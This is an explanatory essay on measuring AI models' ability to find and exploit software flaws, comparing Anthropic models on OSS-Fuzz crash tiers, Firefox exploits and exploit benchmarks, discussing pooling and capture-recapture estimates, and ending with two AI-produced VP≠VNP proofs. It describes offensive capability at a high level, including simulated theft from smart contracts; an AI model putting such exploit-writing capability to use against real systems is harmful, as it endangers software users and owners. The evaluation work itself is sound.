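Carlini and colleagues compared three of Anthropic's models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz. The projects have roughly 7,000 entry points, where a tester can feed data into the code. The team ran each model once per entry point and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash (tier 1) to complete control over which instructions the program carries out next (tier 5).

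| Tier | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 to 175 | 150 to 175 | 595 at tiers 1 and 2 together |
| 2 | About 100 | About 100 | (included above) |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | A handful at tiers 3 and 4 together |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | (included above) |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

This design fixes the targets, the number of attempts and the grading. It also avoids arguments over which crashes count as vulnerabilities, because the grade depends only on what the model made the program do.

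The size of Mythos Preview's lead at the lower tiers depends on whether the older models' tier 1 counts include runs that went on to tier 2. If they don't, each older model caused about 250 to 275 crashes at these tiers, and Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many. If they do, Mythos Preview caused 3.4 to 4 times as many as each older model.

There is no such doubt at tier 5, where Mythos Preview achieved all ten results. If Opus 4.6 had been equally likely to achieve each one, the chance of all ten going to Mythos Preview would be about one in a thousand. All ten targets were fully patched, so Mythos Preview was presumably using unfixed flaws.

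A severity scale doesn't determine how many basic crashes are worth one complete takeover. This comparison doesn't require an answer, because Mythos Preview leads in total crashes, in crashes at tier 3 or above, and in tier 5 crashes alone. If Opus 4.6 had caused more basic crashes and Mythos Preview more severe ones, the ranking would have depended on how the tiers were weighted.

The 595 crashes may come from fewer than 595 flaws, since several entry points can lead to the same faulty code. The scale also combines the ability to find a flaw with the ability to exploit it, so two models that find the same flaw can end up on different tiers. Each model had only one run per entry point, so the results don't show how the older models would do with a hundred.

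In mathematics, Epoch AI also fixes the targets, the number of runs and the token budget, but it retires each problem once someone has solved it, so later models are tested on a different set.

### Past discoveries as a fixed test

An evaluator can also use one model's discoveries to test the next. After Opus 4.6 found flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, Anthropic's researchers asked it to write exploits for those flaws, which are programs that use a flaw to do something an attacker wants. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in another 29 attempts.

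The number of attempts for Mythos Preview is not reported, so its success rate is unknown. Still, extra attempts alone can hardly explain its 181 successes, because Opus 4.6, at its own success rate, would have needed tens of thousands of attempts to reach that number.

The 181 successes also involved fewer than 181 flaws. Opus 4.6 had reported only 112 bugs in the whole browser, so Mythos Preview must have succeeded more than once on some of them. The test program imitated one part of Firefox but left out the browser's sandbox and some of its other defences, so these exploits would not have been enough to take over a user's computer.

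Reusing the flaws lets Anthropic compare two models on the same task, but later models may have learned about Mozilla's published fixes in training, which would contaminate the test.

The first model's abilities also determine which items are in the test. This matters less for a test of writing exploits, but it would ruin a test of finding flaws. Opus 4.6 would score 100% by definition, and the test would leave out every flaw that only Mythos Preview could find.

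### Why Anthropic added exploit benchmarks

In May 2026, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, explained why Anthropic wanted fixed benchmarks as well as searches for unknown flaws. They call the searches qualitative evaluations, which are helpful for showcasing what a model can do but don't measure it precisely. In April, no public exploit benchmark had been hard enough for Mythos Preview. A month later they had results from two new ones and an updated version of a third:

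| Benchmark | Items | Conditions | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 patched flaws in V8 | Same test program, 300 turns, three trials in each of two variants | Level of control reached, in five tiers |
| ExploitGym | 898 patched flaws in open-source projects, V8 and Linux | Same prompts, two hours, each developer's recommended harness | Successful exploits |
| SCONE-bench | 12 flaws in smart contracts | Best of eight trials | Money taken in a simulation |

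Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money.

On ExploitBench, every model could trigger the flaws it was shown, so a test that required only a crash would have rated them about the same. The models differed at the higher tiers. Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model reached it with the standard test program, but one other entry reached it on two flaws using its developer's private software. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, and the benchmark's makers verified the results.

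ExploitGym shows how a definition changes the gap between two models. Each task comes with one flaw for the model to use, but a model sometimes gets in through another:

| What counts as a success | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the intended flaw | 157 | 15 | 10.5 |
| Any flaw | 226 | 36 | 6.3 |

The narrow count suits an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, while the broad count suits someone worried about attacks, since an attacker can use any flaw that works. The narrow count also involves more judgement, because another model determines whether the exploit used the intended flaw.

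Ten minor finds may matter less than one serious one, and SCONE-bench addresses this by weighting its items by money. Mythos Preview took $35 million in the simulation, about 75% more than the next model. But the simulation had only 12 contracts, and Cheng and colleagues attribute the gap largely to Mythos Preview being the only model that exploited all of them. One contract that holds a lot of money can therefore decide the ranking. The amount in a contract determines how much harm a flaw can do, but it has little to do with how hard the flaw is to find.

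The flaws in all three benchmarks are public. SCONE-bench uses only flaws reported after every tested model's training data ended, but ExploitBench includes a flaw from 2023, long before that cut-off. ExploitBench's makers scan the transcripts for some kinds of cheating, but a scan can't reveal everything a model remembers. There is good evidence that Mythos Preview did more than recall an answer for the 2023 flaw. Published exploits for it worked only some of the time, and Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, who helped build the benchmark, had privately discussed the plan it used with another expert, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

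ExploitBench and ExploitGym also give the model a specific flaw to use. They measure what a model can do with a flaw, so they complement a search for unknown flaws but can't replace it.

### Pooling the finds

Researchers who test search engines also lack a complete answer key, because nobody can read millions of documents to find every one relevant to a query. Their solution is pooling, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has used since 1992 in TREC, a yearly series of tests. Assessors read only the top results from the competing systems and treat the relevant documents among them as the complete set. A system's recall is the share of that set that it found.

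The same can be done with flaws. Suppose model A finds 60 confirmed flaws in a program and model B finds 50, including 20 that A also found. The pool contains 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 flaws, so A's share is 67% and B's is 56%.

Pooling disadvantages a model that did not contribute to the pool. Suppose model C arrives later and finds 45 flaws, of which 15 are in the pool and 30 are new. An evaluator who uses the old pool as the answer key would credit C with 15 of 90, or 17%. If experts check the 30 new flaws and add them, the pool grows to 120 and C's share rises to 37.5%, while A's falls to 50% and B's to 42%. Scoring C fairly therefore requires more expert checking and changes the scores of A and B, even though nobody has run them again.

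### Estimating what every model missed

The pool contains only what somebody found. Capture-recapture, a method from ecology, uses the overlap between two searches to estimate how much both missed. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, an ecologist catches some, marks them and puts them back. If 40% of a second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about 40% of all the fish. Software engineers have applied the same reasoning to two reviewers looking for errors in the same program.

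If the first search finds *n*₁ items, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* items appear in both, the estimated total is

*n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

For models A and B, this is 60 × 50 / 20 = 150. Together they found 90 of these, which leaves an estimated 60 that both missed.

| Model | Flaws found | Share of the pool (90) | Share of the estimated total (150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 67% | 40% |
| B | 50 | 56% | 33% |

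A found 1.2 times as many flaws as B, so its share is 1.2 times as large whichever method's total the evaluator uses. The two methods also let the evaluator estimate how many flaws each model missed.

The formula assumes that the searches are independent and that a model is equally likely to find any of the flaws. Real flaws differ in difficulty, and two models tend to find the same easy ones. This makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. Suppose the program contains 15 easy flaws and 315 hard ones. Both models find all the easy flaws, A finds 45 of the hard ones and B finds 35. If chance alone determines which hard flaws they find, they will share about five of them. A has then found 60 flaws and B 50, with about 20 shared, as before, so the estimate is still 150. The true total is 330, so A has found 18% of the flaws, not the 40% that the estimate implies.

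The estimate can also be too high. If one model is good at finding memory errors and the other at finding logic errors, they will find few of the same flaws, which inflates the estimate. Missed matches between reports also inflate it. If the evaluator fails to notice that the two reports in each of five pairs describe the same flaw, the overlap falls from 20 to 15 and the estimate rises from 150 to 200.

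Both models must also search the same version of the program. If developers fix the first model's findings before the second scan, as they did in curl, the second model can't find those flaws. The overlap is then close to zero, and the estimate becomes very large or impossible to calculate.

Pooling is already used to evaluate language models in TREC, its original setting, where teams now enter search systems built on them. None of the headline figures from the eight cases comes from either method. The seven systems in the AI Cyber Challenge searched the same software in the same period, so the natural flaws they found would make a reasonable pool.

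CyberGym's published counts are enough to try capture-recapture on two language models. GPT-4.1 found seven unknown flaws in 431 projects and GPT-5 found 22, including four that GPT-4.1 also found. The estimated total is 7 × 22 / 4, or about 39. That would mean GPT-5 found more than half of all the flaws, which isn't credible because the AI Cyber Challenge teams found 25 natural flaws in only ten projects. An overlap of four is too small for a reliable estimate, and both models probably found mainly the easiest flaws. Planting errors gives the evaluator a known total, but only for the planted errors.

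### When another model finds the same flaw

If a cheaper model can find what an expensive one found, the expensive model may have no special ability. In June, Schneier wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. His post gave no evidence, and a commenter replied that Schneier couldn't know this without the data that Anthropic was holding back.

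Anthropic's own account supports a milder version of the claim. Carlini and colleagues describe Opus 4.6 and similar models as extremely competent at finding vulnerabilities, and Opus 4.6 found serious ones almost everywhere they looked. They report that Mythos Preview finds more vulnerabilities, and more severe ones, but that the two models differ most in writing exploits.

Someone could test the claim by showing a smaller model the code that contains one of the stronger model's published finds. If the smaller model spots the flaw, it can evidently recognise it, but the person who chose the code has already done most of the search. For the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, anyone who starts from the right file can skip most of the thousand or so runs that Anthropic paid for. Even a short description of the flaw more than doubled GPT-4.1's success rate in CyberGym.

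Testing a model only on the code that contains the flaw also fails to measure false positives. Suppose a program has 1,000 files, one of which contains a serious flaw. A small model reports a flaw in that file 80% of the time, but it also reports flaws in 30% of the clean files. A test on the faulty file alone would show only the 80% success rate. On the whole program, the model would raise about 300 false alarms, with the true report, if there is one, mixed in among them.

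This objection is less serious if a crash detector can reject the false alarms automatically. A cheap model that examines every file might then find as much as an expensive one for the same money, even if each run is much less likely to succeed. No such detector exists for logic errors, so people would have to read all 300 reports.

A fair test would therefore have both models search the whole program with the same budget and the same checker, and would count their false positives. It could still give the models some guidance. Carlini and colleagues also started each run from a particular file, after having the model rank the files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, but nobody knew beforehand which file contained the bug.

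The smaller model's training data must also end before the flaw became public.

### Two proofs of VP ≠ VNP on one day

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of the same famous conjecture, a rare case of the two companies' models making the same discovery. Leslie Valiant made the conjecture in the late 1970s. It is about the determinant and the permanent, two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into a single number. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the first row and *c* and *d* in the second, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger grids, both are calculated from products that take one number from each row and column. The permanent adds all of these products, while the determinant subtracts some of them.

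The number of products grows very fast, and a grid with 20 rows has more than two quintillion. The determinant has shortcuts that need only a polynomial number of additions and multiplications, which means the number grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, the number of rows. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow explains that this conjecture is the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the most famous open question in computer science, but doesn't settle it.

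Both companies proved the conjecture, and both proofs come with Lean code. As Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports, Anthropic's result is slightly stronger. It shows that computing the permanent takes at least about

2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3))

operations, where *c* is a constant. OpenAI's result has the exponent 5/4 in place of 4/3. A polynomial such as *n*^*k* equals 2^(*k* log *n*) if the logarithm is to base 2, so either bound eventually exceeds every polynomial.

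The difference between 4/3 and 5/4 is real but tiny. If the constants are the same, Anthropic's bound raises two to a power that is (log *n*)^(1/12) times the power in OpenAI's. That factor reaches two only when *n* is 2^4096, a number with more than 1,200 digits. Both bounds are also far below the roughly 2^*n* operations that the best known methods need.

Each proof shows that a company's AI system could solve this problem at least once. That is a strong result for each system, but it is little evidence of which is better. To compare them, we would need to know how many attempts each system made, how much computing it used, what help people gave it, and which other problems it failed to solve. Anthropic's proof came from an internal research version of Claude, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), so it isn't direct evidence of what the company's public models can do.

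Publishing first is also a poor measure. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) reports that the two proofs were released 3 hours and 47 minutes apart, but either system could have found its proof days or weeks earlier. The same report puts Anthropic's Lean code at 73,000 lines and OpenAI's at 440,000. A shorter formal proof may come from a simpler argument or from tidier code, so length doesn't show which system did better mathematics.

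The proofs are more useful for judging whether the discoveries were independent. OpenAI published so much Lean code within four hours of Anthropic's release that it had probably found its proof before it could read Anthropic's. But Aaronson, who had studied the proofs only briefly, thought that both compress the problem and then use diagonalization, an old technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. 张 reports that they share some ideas but differ in some key steps. Both systems could draw on the same published mathematics, which may have led them to similar ideas.

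For the same reason, we can't use this shared discovery in a capture-recapture estimate of how many problems the two systems could solve. That method needs two searches that sample the same set of problems independently. This problem was famous, so two companies looking for impressive results were both likely to try it.

People can use the same model to get separate proofs for one problem. Hall reports in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and two cryptographers in the University of California system did this in July 2026. Both groups used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, but in different ways. Some of the differences between Anthropic's and OpenAI's proofs may likewise come from how people used the models.
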